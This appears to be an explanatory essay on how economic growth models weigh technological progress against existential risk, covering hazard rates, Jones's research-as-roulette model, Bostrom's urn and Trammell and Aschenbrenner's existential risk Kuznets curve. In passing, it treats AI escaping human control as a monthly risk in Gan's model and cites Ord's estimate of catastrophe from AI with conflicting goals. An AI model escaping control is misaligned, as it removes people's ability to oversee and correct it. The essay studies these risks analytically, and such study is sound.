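# Technological progress and existential risk: what growth models of advanced AI show

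## The question and the concepts needed to answer it

Technological progress has made people richer and longer-lived, but it has also produced nuclear weapons and the means to engineer pathogens. Scientists, philosophers and economists have argued for decades about how it affects the odds of human survival. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. Some think faster progress makes such a catastrophe more likely. Others think it makes one less likely, because societies spend less time in a dangerous period and become rich enough to pay for safety. Artificial intelligence has intensified the debate, since many people expect it both to speed up economic growth and to bring dangers of its own.

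Most disasters, even terrible ones, do not meet the definition. A pandemic that killed a billion people would not count if the survivors rebuilt. In an interview with Andy Fitch about his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord gave two cases besides extinction that would count: a collapse so severe that people remain foragers forever, and a global totalitarian regime that nobody can ever overthrow.

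### Probability and value

The dispute mixes two questions. The first, about probability, is whether faster progress changes the chance that humanity ever suffers an existential catastrophe. The second, about value, is whether the benefits of faster progress are worth the risk if it raises that chance. Someone can believe that AI might kill everyone and still want it built, much as a patient may choose a dangerous operation.

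The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner work on the probability. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), they argue that people who care about long-term survival should usually want technology to move faster, and that the trade-off between prosperity and survival is "typically illusory". Chad Jones, an economist at Stanford University, works on the value. In his 2024 paper on AI, he takes the trade-off as given and asks how much risk the growth is worth. *AI acceleration*, an essay in the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, presents Jones as offering "a different take" from Trammell and Aschenbrenner. The two positions are compatible, because some of the choices Jones weighs never arise if acceleration lowers risk, and a society needs something like his calculation if acceleration raises it.

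Much also depends on whether a model assumes that stagnation is safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, complain that other economists study settings in which "stagnation is perfectly safe". In such a setting, new technology can only add risk, and the only question left is how much risk its benefits justify. But once a risky technology exists, stagnation is dangerous too, and faster progress might reduce that danger.

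In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) also rejects the safe baseline, but to answer the question about value. He uses what philosophers call a person-affecting standard, counting only the interests of people now alive, nearly all of whom will otherwise die of ageing and disease. He supposes that they have 40 years left on average, and that medicine designed by a superintelligence would give them about 1,400. Launching a superintelligence immediately then raises their expected lifespan if (1 − x) × 1,400 exceeds 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone at once. This holds for any x below 97%. That threshold depends on the person-affecting standard. An impersonal standard also gives weight to all the generations that might otherwise have lived, so a far smaller chance of extinction could outweigh the gain. Bostrom leaves that analysis for later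 work.

The answer about value can also depend directly on the answer about probability. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) uses a thought experiment in which every kind of progress comes one year sooner. If humanity's end has a fixed calendar date, such as when the sun burns out, people skip a year at today's quality of life and gain a year at the final, presumably much higher, quality. If humanity instead ends when it reaches some deadly invention, the end also comes a year sooner, and the net effect is one lost year. The long record of progress improving people's lives does not show which case applies.

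### From *The Limits to Growth* to the pause letter

The idea that humanity might destroy itself is fairly new. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite the historian Thomas Moynihan for the view that it essentially did not exist 300 years ago. According to Ord, the risks humanity poses to itself have exceeded natural risks since the atomic bomb.

In 1972 the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, officials and business people, published *The Limits to Growth*. The report used a computer model to argue that if population and industry kept growing as they had, both would outrun the planet's resources and collapse within about a century. Its concern was the size of the economy, whereas later writers focused on the dangers of inventions. The astronomer Carl Sagan described the present as a "time of perils", a temporary period of high danger that humanity must get through, and the philosophers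 Derek Parfit and Toby Ord explored what that would mean for anyone who cares about the distant future.

By March 2023 the worry had narrowed to AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with more than 31,000 signatures, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its signatories wanted laboratories to spend the time on shared safety protocols. They said explicitly that they were not asking for a pause on AI development in general, let alone on technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's central result, by contrast, concerns a balanced acceleration, in which every technology advances together. Holding back one dangerous technology while its safeguards catch up is a different policy, which they acknowledge may well reduce risk.

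Proposals since then have become more quantitative. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed capping the existential risk that each leading AI company may run, for example at 1% a month. Gan (2026) analyses this proposal in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*.

### Hazard rate, survival and cumulative risk

That 1% a month is a hazard rate, the probability of existential catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. Hazards add up over time, but the total is not a probability. In Gan's example, twelve monthly hazards of 0.01 add up to 0.12, which translates into a chance of about 11% over the year, since 1 − e^(−0.12) is roughly 0.113. The chance is below 12% because each month's hazard applies only if the earlier months passed safely. The gap between the summed hazard and the probability widens as the hazard grows, so a 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds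 to a summed hazard of about 1.39.

The cumulative risk, X, is the hazard rate summed over all future time. The probability that humanity never suffers an existential catastrophe is e^(−X). Humanity has some chance of a very long future if X is finite, but none if X is infinite.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation uses a present hazard rate of 0.1% a year, following a much-cited figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. If that rate stayed constant, the hazards would sum to 0.1 over a century, and humanity would survive with a probability of about 90%. The probability would fall to 37% over a thousand years and about 1 in 22,000 over ten thousand, and would keep shrinking towards zero. A smaller constant rate would only delay this. A long future therefore requires a hazard rate that falls towards zero, and it has to fall fast enough, as the third path below illustrates.

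| Hazard rate, starting at 0.1% a year | Survival over 100 years | Survival over 10,000 years | Survival for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 90% | 0.005% | 0 |
| Falls by 1% of its value each year | 94% | 90% | 90% |
| Halves by year 100, falls to a tenth by year 900, and so on in proportion to 1/(100 + years elapsed) | 93% | 63% | 0 |

On the third path the hazard rate approaches zero, but its sum still grows without limit. The sum grows so slowly that the chance of survival drops below 10% only after about a trillion years. When an economist writes that survival is "impossible" in some model, they mean over infinite time, and this can be true of a world that looks quite safe for as long as anyone would plan.

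If the hazard rate were 0.1%, nearly all of the risk would have to come from human activity. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite researchers who used the record of natural disasters and the typical lifespans of mammal species to estimate that the natural rate is below one in 870,000 a year.

### State risk and transition risk

Whether faster progress helps depends heavily on where the hazard comes from. State risk comes from having reached a level of technology, and it lasts as long as society stays there. Once many people know how to engineer a deadly pathogen, somebody might release one in any year until vaccines and early detection make the attempt hopeless. If the hazard rate is 0.1% a year and those defences are 50 years off, the chance of catastrophe before they arrive is about 4.9%. If faster progress brings them in 25 years, the chance falls to about 2.5%.

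Transition risk comes from developing or introducing a new technology, such as an AI system more capable than any before it, because nobody fully knows what the system will do until it exists. Suppose there are ten such steps ahead, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe. Humanity has about a 90% chance of getting through all ten, whether they take ten years or a hundred. Stopping for good after five would raise that to 95%. Going slower helps only if the extra time makes each step safer, which is what advocates of delay hope for. Bostrom, who distinguished transition risk from state risk in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, has also compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, some of which may be deadly. *State vs. step risk*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the EA Forum that calls transition risk "step risk", concludes that there is a general reason to get out of risky states quickly,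 but no general presumption for or against taking risky steps quickly.

AI poses both state and transition risks. In Gan's model, a system already in use might escape human control in any month, which is a state risk, and each advance to a stronger system adds a transition risk. Slowing development spreads the same advances over more months, so it adds state risk and leaves transition risk unchanged, apart from whatever safety research achieves in the meantime. A full pause removes transition risk while it lasts, but state risk continues because the existing systems stay in use.

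Much of the disagreement about speed depends on how the dangers of waiting compare with the danger of creating advanced AI. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book, he judged the dangers of a world without advanced AI to be low by comparison. If he is right, delay reduces the chance of survival only slightly. A person who thinks today's nuclear and biological risks are large will see every year of delay as another year of exposure to them.

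### Weighing the gains: the planner, discounting and CRRA utility

To decide whether benefits justify a risk, economists imagine a social planner, a decision-maker who chooses policy to maximise total expected welfare. No such person exists. The device forces an author to state how much each outcome is worth, and then to stick to it. The planner in *Existential Risk and Growth* adds up, over all future time,

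e^(−ρt) × S(t) × u(C(t)).

Here u(C(t)) is the welfare, or utility, people get from consumption at time t. S(t) is the probability that humanity has survived until then. The remaining term is the discount factor, which shrinks over time at the discount rate ρ.

Discounting means giving less weight to welfare the later it comes. At 2% a year, a common choice and the one in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, a unit of welfare 35 years from now counts for half as much as one today, and a unit 500 years from now counts for less than a twenty-thousandth. Part of the rate can represent unavoidable natural risks. The rest is impatience, and many philosophers, including Parfit and Ord, think a society should not be impatient about the welfare of later generations. The choice of rate matters greatly for the question of value, because a planner who discounts at 2% gives almost no weight to losing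 everything after the next few centuries. The probability of survival, e^(−X), contains no discount rate, so discounting affects it only when the planner's patience determines how much a society spends on safety.

The other ingredient is how quickly extra consumption loses its value. An additional thousand dollars means more to a poor person than to a rich one. The standard formula, called CRRA (for constant relative risk aversion), captures this with a single parameter, gamma:

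u(C) = (C^(1 − gamma) − 1) / (1 − gamma),

or the natural logarithm of C when gamma equals 1. The scale sets C = 1 at the level of consumption where life is no better than death, so that both have a utility of zero. Each doubling of consumption divides the value of the next dollar by 2 to the power of gamma. With gamma at 1 the next dollar is worth half as much, and with gamma at 2 a quarter as much.

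When gamma is above 1, the exponent 1 − gamma is negative, so C^(1 − gamma) shrinks towards zero as C grows, and utility approaches a ceiling of 1/(gamma − 1). When gamma is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, although at exactly 1 it rises slowly.

| Consumption | Utility, gamma = 0.5 | Utility, gamma = 1 | Utility, gamma = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 61 | 6.9 | 0.999 |
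| 1,000,000 | 1,998 | 13.8 | 0.999999 |
| Without limit | No ceiling | No ceiling | 1 |

A simple gamble shows how much gamma matters. People consume 10 units each, and a new technology will either raise that to 1,000 permanently or kill everyone immediately. With gamma at 2, the planner accepts the gamble only if the chance of death is below about 10%. Even infinite wealth would hardly raise that limit, because consuming 10 units already gives people nine-tenths of the maximum possible utility. With gamma at 1, the planner accepts a chance of death of up to 67%, and with gamma at 0.5, up to 93%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports the same pattern in a full model of AI. When gamma is above 1, the planner tolerates very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth. When gamma is 1 or below, the planner tolerates much more, and the amount rises with the growth AI offers.

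A society whose appetite for consumption is nearly satisfied will spend heavily on safety. The same threshold therefore matters for survival in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model, where humanity has a chance of lasting only if gamma exceeds 1. They use 1.5 as a central estimate from macroeconomics. Economists get such estimates from ordinary behaviour, such as how people's hours of work respond to their wages. Applying them to people a thousand times richer, or to the end of the world, requires a lot of confidence in the formula.

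### What a growth model can and cannot show

A growth model is a small set of equations that describes how an economy turns workers, machines and ideas into output, and how the supply of each changes from year to year. An economist picks starting values and solves the equations forward in time, by algebra or by computer. Economists use some of these models to predict how AI will affect growth. Models of existential risk add an equation for the hazard rate. A model shows what follows from a set of assumptions and which of them the result depends on. It can also refute a sweeping claim. For example, one coherent model in which faster growth lowers the risk of extinction is enough to disprove the claim that faster growth must raise it.

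A growth model cannot show that its assumptions are true. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation gives humanity a 65% chance of surviving for ever from today. They set the parameters of the hazard equation so that today's rate would be about 0.1% and would start falling in about 25 years, partly to make the illustration clear. The 65% depends on those choices, so it is not a forecast. Likewise, the 75% chance of losing control of AI at full speed in Gan's scenario is an input, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

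Economists can check the growth half of such a model against a long record of output and incomes. For the hazard half, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that if other plausible models overturn their result, this will raise questions "which can only be answered empirically". Ord's remarks to Fitch suggest this will be hard, since pinning down a 1% probability by experiment might take a thousand trials and ten occurrences of the event. There are no past human extinctions to count, so every hazard rate in this literature is a matter of judgement.

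## Bostrom's urn and Jones's Russian roulette: each new technology as a gamble

The simplest argument that progress endangers humanity treats every invention as a gamble. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom pictures an urn whose balls are possible ideas, discoveries and technologies. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning harmful or mixed. Nobody has yet drawn a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom credits luck for this, not careful policy. People cannot put balls back, so if the urn holds a black ball and research continues, somebody will eventually draw it.

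### Easy nukes

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines different physics, in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

Szilard could not have kept this secret for long. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the knowledge further. A government ban on nuclear physics would have left unemployed physicists to speculate about the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery anyway. Governments could have tried to confiscate the materials instead, but probably only after the first few cities had been destroyed. In Bostrom's optimistic version,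 people abandon the cities and live without glass or electricity, under constant surveillance. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build one.

The hypothesis in Bostrom's title is that the urn holds at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He means roughly the present world, in which police cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely in this condition. Many act out of ordinary self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even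 at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. This is well below existential catastrophe, so the hypothesis could be true even if humanity were certain to survive. He mentions a stronger version about existential catastrophe but does not pursue it. He leaves open whether the weaker version is true, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

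### What could make a ball black

Easy nukes are dangerous because they would let anyone cause mass destruction. The more damage a weapon does, the less easy it has to be to make before it threatens civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small bomb, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably escape destruction. If the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions from a single release, he would expect civilisation to fall within a few years. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons.

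Other black balls could cause catastrophe without any fanatics. By the mid-1960s each superpower could retaliate after a surprise nuclear attack, partly because missile submarines were so hard to find. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that struck first could have destroyed the other and escaped fairly lightly, and fear alone might have pushed either into war. Bostrom calls this a "safe first strike". In another case, which he calls "worse global warming", no single actor can do much damage. If the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is, ordinary driving, farming and manufacturing might together have caused 15 or 20°C of warming.

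A new technology could also cause a catastrophe by accident. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American bomb project, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 proved them right. In 1954 American scientists calculated that a new bomb, Castle Bravo, would yield about 6 megatons, and at most 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two isotopes of lithium in it would not contribute to the explosion. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in the calculation about lithium and not the one about the atmosphere.

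Bostrom does not recommend ending research. He argues that halting invention everywhere would be unrealistic, and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. Protecting against black balls in general would require far more effective policing and global governance and, for some of them, real-time worldwide surveillance. These measures are dangerous too, since they could lead to permanent global totalitarianism, which Ord counts as an existential catastrophe.

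### When to stop playing

In *Life and Growth*, Jones (2016) treats the gamble as an economic decision. Research usually makes people richer but occasionally kills them, and he asks whether a society should ever decide it is rich enough and stop doing research.

In the 2013 version of *Life and Growth*, each generation consists of one person, who lives for a single period and inherits enough knowledge to consume an amount c. That person makes one choice. Without research, consumption stays at c and there is no danger. With research, consumption rises by a proportion g, except that with a small probability π the research kills the person instead. Since death has a utility of zero, research is worthwhile if

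(1 − π) × u(c(1 + g)) > u(c).

For small steps this is approximately

g > [π / (1 − π)] × [u(c) / (u′(c) × c)],

where u′(c) is the value of one more unit of consumption. The last bracket is the value of a year of life, or here of one period of life. It takes the welfare a person gets from being alive, converts it into consumption, and expresses it as a multiple of what the person already consumes. The growth on offer and the risk never change, so the decision depends entirely on how this value moves as people get richer.

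With CRRA utility, scaled so that life at consumption c = 1 is no better than death, a year of life is worth (c^(gamma − 1) − 1) / (gamma − 1) years' consumption. When gamma is 2, this is c − 1, so a year of life is worth nine years' consumption to a person who consumes 10 units and 999 to a person who consumes 1,000. One more step of research raises consumption by the same percentage for both, but the life the richer person risks is worth over a hundred times as many years' consumption. At some level of consumption the risk outweighs the gain, and research stops for good. When gamma is 0.5, the value of a year of life never exceeds two years' consumption, however high consumption rises. If each step carries a 1% risk, research is then worth continuing for ever as long as each step offers growth of more than about 2%.

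Suppose consumption starts at 2, and each step raises it by 10% and carries a 1% chance of death. Jones's exact condition then gives the following results.

| Gamma | Consumption at which research stops | Steps taken | Chance of surviving all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 17 | 84% |
| 1.5 | 31 | 29 | 75% |
| 1 | About 12,500 | 92 | 40% |
| 0.5 | Never | No limit | 0 |

Research stops even when gamma is 1, where utility has no ceiling. Growth ends because the value of life rises faster than consumption, which can happen with or without a ceiling on utility. In an early draft of *Life and Growth*, Jones (2010) gives the example of someone who already eats sushi for lunch, dinner and a midnight snack. Having it for breakfast too would add little, so this person would do better to buy extra days on which to eat it.

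In the 2013 version, a disaster kills one generation and another is born afterwards. The last column of the table instead treats a disaster as the end of humanity, an interpretation the 2010 draft spells out. If gamma is below 1, the economy grows until a catastrophe, which is certain to happen. If gamma is 1 or more, society eventually stops gambling on new technologies and lasts forever if no disaster has happened by then.

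Jones's answer assumes that society can stop research and that stopping is safe. In his model one person decides for everyone, but under Bostrom's semi-anarchic condition nobody can. A rich country might decide that the next draw is no longer worth the risk while a poorer rival, or a single laboratory, still finds it attractive. Jones's model also leaves out dangers that outlast the research, such as pathogens and warheads.

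### Research that saves lives

Jones thought the roulette model was incomplete for a different reason: research has probably saved many more lives than it has taken. In his richer model, some scientists work on ideas that raise consumption and others on ideas that save lives, such as new drugs, airbags and pollution scrubbers. The death rate is h^(−beta), where h is the quantity of life-saving goods per person and beta measures how well they work. With beta at 0.3, a 10% increase in life-saving goods cuts the death rate by about 3%.

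If a fixed share of scientists and workers stays in each sector, consumption and life-saving goods both grow at the same rate and the death rate falls towards zero. Jones shows that a planner would usually do something else. As people grow richer, the value of each life rises relative to consumption at a speed set by gamma − 1. As safety improves, the number of deaths left to prevent falls at a speed set by beta. If gamma exceeds 1 + beta, the value of life wins the race, and the planner moves an ever larger share of scientists and workers into saving lives. Consumption keeps growing, but only at the following fraction of the feasible rate:

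[1 + beta × (1 + k)] / [1 + (gamma − 1) × (1 + k)].

Here k is the long-run growth in income per person that comes with each 1% of population growth. With gamma at 2, beta at 0.3 and k at 1, consumption grows at just over half the feasible rate. Growth in total output does not slow, because the life-saving sector accounts for the rest.

Jones's evidence suggests that this is the relevant case. Between 1960 and 2007, age-adjusted American death rates fell by 1.2% a year while health spending rose by 4.1% a year. If spending caused the entire decline, beta is about 0.29, and if it caused only part of it, beta is lower. Gamma then only needs to be above about 1.3. Many studies estimate that it is, although Jones cites two that suggest it may be below 1. Health's share of American research spending rose from about 7% in 1960 to about 25% in 2007, as the model would predict, but Jones acknowledges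 that other causes could explain the rise.

The richer model contains no dangerous inventions, so it is not further evidence that progress is dangerous. In that model, consumption research gives way to life-saving research only because scientists cannot do both at once. Research stops altogether only in the roulette model, where the risk of death is tied to growth. Jones writes that economists have little information about which model is closer to the truth.

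### Has technology raised the risk so far?

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use how long humans have already lasted to estimate how much risk they faced before they had dangerous technology. If natural disasters drive a species extinct at a constant rate μ, its chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. At an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, they would have had about one chance in a million of lasting that long, so a rate that high is almost impossible. At 1 in 87,000 a year, they would have had one chance in ten, so that rate is unlikely but can't be ruled out.

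The more familiar bound of 1 in 870,000 a year comes from applying the weaker one-in-ten test to the two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared. This count is generous, because several human species have died out since then. The highest extinction rate Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals works out to about 1 in 560,000 a year, which is above this bound but far below the more cautious bounds.

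A long record of survival might also be luck, since no member of a species that died out early is around to study its history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this and found that it makes little difference. If extinction rates had been very high, the few species that produced scientists would mostly have done so quickly, and those scientists would look back on a short past. In the researchers' simplest model, correcting for this effect loosens the bounds by less than a factor of two. The correction becomes large only if scientists were very unlikely to appear much sooner than they did, which the researchers find implausible.

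The cautious bound puts natural extinction risk below about 0.7% a century, and the tighter one puts it at about 0.01%. Both cover only dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history. The risk humans have added could be large or tiny, so neither bound shows that the total is close to Stern's 0.1% a year.

The best-known estimate of existential risk is Ord's personal judgement. In *The Precipice*, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at 1 in 6, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Spread evenly over the century, that is a hazard rate of about 0.18% a year. Ord attributed 1 in 10 to AI whose goals conflict with human ones, 1 in 30 to engineered pandemics, and only 1 in 1,000 each to nuclear war and climate change. Most of his total was therefore a forecast about technologies that nobody had yet developed.

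Ord asked readers not to treat his estimates as completely objective. He explains that they are meant to show only "the right order of magnitude", in a passage quoted in the online commentary *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*. Participants in forecasting tournaments have generally given lower estimates.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord said that none of his risk estimates had changed much. He thought nuclear risk had risen and climate risk had fallen, and found the changes in pandemics and AI too mixed to call. His remarks on AI are now nearly three years old, a long time in that field. The climate update shows that such estimates can fall without the world becoming any safer. His estimate fell partly because of lower emissions, but also because scientists narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C.

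Nuclear weapons are the one case with a record to examine. The superpowers' arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that if just 0.1% of nuclear wars led to extinction, the extinction risk in 1962 alone would have been more than four times their most cautious bound on the natural rate. However, the 0.1% is an illustrative assumption, and Kennedy's odds were one participant's impression. Historians still disagree about how close the two sides came to war.

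The absence of a nuclear war since then proves little either way. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb 77 years ago. If the chance of nuclear war had been 3% in each year since, the world would still have had about a one in ten chance of avoiding it, so by the standard behind the 1 in 870,000 figure, the record only just counts against a risk that high. The record also cannot distinguish a risk of 0.1% a year from one of 0.01%, since the world would very probably have avoided nuclear war under either. And a nuclear war would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe. Ord knows of no scientific pathway by which an all-out war with today's arsenals would lead to extinction, though he expected the arsenals to grow. The nuclear record is good evidence that technology has made enormous disasters possible, but much weaker evidence that it has put human survival in doubt.

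### More draws and faster draws

All this evidence compares a world that has certain technologies with one that lacks them, so at most it shows that drawing more balls is dangerous. Neither the urn nor the roulette model gives any reason to think that drawing the same balls sooner is more dangerous.

The ten steps discussed earlier, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe, can also be treated as draws from the urn. A society that draws once a year and stops after the tenth draw finishes in ten years, while one that draws once a decade takes a hundred years to make the same ten draws.

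| Years from now | Fast society: draws made | Fast society: chance of survival so far | Slow society: draws made | Slow society: chance of survival so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90.4% | 1 | 99.0% |
| 50 | 10 | 90.4% | 5 | 95.1% |
| 100 | 10 | 90.4% | 10 | 90.4% |

The fast society has a hazard rate of about 1% a year for ten years, and the slow one about 0.1% a year for a hundred years, so the cumulative risk is about 10% in both.

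For most of the century the slow society appears safer, and anyone who compared the two after ten years would conclude that moving fast had added nine percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. But the slow society still has nine draws to make, so it has postponed its risk without reducing the chance that humanity ever suffers a catastrophe. The delay may still be valuable, because a catastrophe on the fifth draw would come in year 50 instead of year 5, and by then many of the people now alive would have lived out their lives.

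If the fast society kept making one draw a year, its chance of surviving the century, and so a hundred draws, would drop to 37%. The slow society would have the same chance of surviving a hundred draws. In Jones's roulette model, speed does not affect the number of draws, because people stop when they reach a certain level of consumption. In the earlier example with gamma at 2, they take 17 steps, whether these last 17 years or 17 centuries. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that speed does not affect cumulative risk in this model or in Jones's 2024 AI model.

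Speed matters only if the risk of each draw depends on when it happens or on what else is happening, for instance if several experiments at once are more dangerous than the same experiments in sequence. Bostrom gives an example in which waiting would help. Suppose the bomb project's scientists had found a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years of study to be sure. By waiting, they could have learned whether the ball was black before they drew it. Bostrom suspects that the project's leaders might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Germany would build the bomb first.

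Bostrom's urn also gives a reason to develop technology faster. A vulnerability like easy nukes is a state risk, so the danger lasts until somebody invents an affordable defence, if one is possible. That defence is another ball in the same urn, so drawing faster shortens the period of danger.

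## Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model: how faster progress could lower total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main argument for faster progress rests on state risk. They start with a model in which technology alone determines the hazard rate, then add a planner who can give up some consumption for safety.

### Without policy: hazard divided by speed

In the simpler model, the hazard rate depends only on the overall level of technology, A, which covers everything people know how to do, harmful or protective. A world that can engineer pathogens but can also detect them early has one hazard rate, δ(A), which reflects both abilities. Technology rises without limit and passes through every level once, in a fixed order, and an acceleration changes only how fast it passes through them.

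Cumulative risk is a sum over years, but because technology passes each level exactly once, the same total can be added up level by level. The risk at each level is the hazard rate there multiplied by the time society spends there, and faster progress means less time. So

X = ∫ [δ(A) / s(A)] dA, from today's level of technology to infinity,

where s(A) is the speed of progress at level A. Doubling the speed over some range of technology halves the risk from that range and leaves the rest of the sum unchanged.

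Suppose two societies must pass through three dangerous stages, with hazard rates of 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.1% a year, before they reach a stage with almost no risk. The slow society spends 50 years in each stage and the fast one 25.

| Years from now | Slow society: chance of survival so far | Fast society: chance of survival so far |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| 50 | 95.1% | 90.5% |
| 75 | 88.2% | 88.2% |
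| 150 and later | 77.9% | 88.2% |

After 50 years the fast society seems reckless, because it has just come through the worst stage and the slow society has not yet entered it. By year 75 the fast society is out of danger, while the slow one has another 75 years of risk ahead. In slides for a January 2025 conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner called the misleading early impression the "illusion of risky growth". The fast society ends with better odds because risk in this model builds up with time, whereas each draw from Bostrom's urn carried a fixed risk, which left both societies with the same odds.

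The benefit disappears if X is infinite, because subtracting a finite amount from an infinite sum leaves it infinite. Catastrophe is then certain with or without a temporary acceleration. So an acceleration either lowers the probability that humanity ever suffers an existential catastrophe or leaves it at 100%.

A permanent acceleration can even raise the chance of surviving forever above zero. Suppose the hazard rate is 1% a year divided by the technology level A, which starts at 1. If A rises by 1 each year, the cumulative hazard X is infinite and the chance of surviving forever is zero. If A instead grows as (1 + t)², where t is time in years, X is only 0.01 and the chance is 99%. The difference is smaller over finite periods, since even the first society has a 91% chance of lasting ten thousand years.

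The result does not cover a boom that later reverses. If technology jumps ahead for a decade and then falls back to its old path, society spends ten years at a different level of technology without skipping any stage of development. Whether that raises or lowers the risk depends on which level is more dangerous.

### Why stagnation is dangerous in this model

If technology stops for good, the hazard rate stays constant, so a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually, even if further progress would have made survival possible. Aschenbrenner made this argument for general readers in *Securing posterity*, published in Works in Progress, warning that "we would simply stagnate at this high level of risk".

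Going back to earlier technology would not help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to 1924. The hazard rate might be much lower at first, but people would then have to live through the next century's nuclear standoffs and dirty industrialisation again. If the world kept repeating that century, they argue, a catastrophe would presumably happen eventually.

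### Letting a planner buy safety

The simpler model gives no reason to expect the danger to end. If technology has made the world more dangerous so far, people who want to speed it up are relying on what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call a "blind hope" that the trend will reverse. In their fuller model, the trend can reverse because people become willing to pay more for safety as they get richer.

Technology now sets the most that people could consume, and the planner chooses the fraction x that they do consume:

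C = A × x.

The rest, 1 − x, is the price of safety. It includes direct spending, such as monitoring for new diseases, and the income people forgo when a government bans a risky way of producing something. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β,

where δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall scale. Trammell and Aschenbrenner place three conditions on α and β.

They require α to be above zero, so technology always makes the world more dangerous if x stays the same. They thus accept the pessimists' reading of history and assume that the trend would continue without a change in policy.

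They also require β to be larger than α. Replacing x with C/A shows why:

δ = δ̄ × C^β / A^(β − α).

If people kept their consumption constant and spent all further growth on safety, the hazard rate would fall as technology advanced, provided β was larger than α. With α at 1 and β at 2, it would halve each time technology doubled. If β were no larger than α, holding consumption constant would never lower the hazard rate. In that case catastrophe would be certain unless consumption fell to zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard as another way of destroying civilisation.

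Finally, β must be above 1, so that safety spending has diminishing returns. If β is 2, giving up the first tenth of potential consumption removes 19% of the hazard, and giving up another tenth removes a further 17%.

### When the planner starts to pay

Suppose the planner is considering whether to give up another 1% of consumption. The cost in welfare is 1% of C^(1 − gamma), the usual CRRA value of a proportional change in consumption. The benefit is that the hazard rate falls by β%. That is worth β% of δ × v, where v is the total discounted welfare the planner expects from now on if humanity survives today. The planner therefore buys safety until

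C^(1 − gamma) = β × δ × v.

If the left side is larger even when people consume everything they can, safety is not yet worth giving up consumption for. Early on, people are fairly poor and the hazard rate is low, so the planner sets x at 1 and accepts every new technology. While x stays at 1, the hazard rate grows at α times the growth rate of technology.

With gamma above 1, growth gradually reverses this. Another 1% of consumption matters less to richer people, while the hazard rate and the value of the future both rise. At some date the two sides become equal, and from then on the planner gives up an ever larger share of potential consumption. In the long run the hazard rate falls each year by

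g × (β − α) × (gamma − 1) / (β + gamma − 1),

where g is the growth rate of technology. Consumption keeps growing, at g × (β − α) / (β + gamma − 1).

This rise and fall is called the existential risk Kuznets curve, after the environmental Kuznets curve. The environmental version is the hypothesis that pollution rises as a poor country industrialises and falls once its people are rich enough to want clean air. The hazard formula closely resembles the pollution formula in a 1998 paper by the economist Nancy Stokey.

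An acceleration still helps by shortening the time spent at each level of technology, and now it can also help by making the planner more careful at each level. If people expect faster growth, v is larger because there is more to lose, so the planner is willing to give up more to protect it.

### Why survival requires gamma above 1

After the switch date, the planner's rule fixes the hazard rate at

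δ = C^(1 − gamma) / (β × v).

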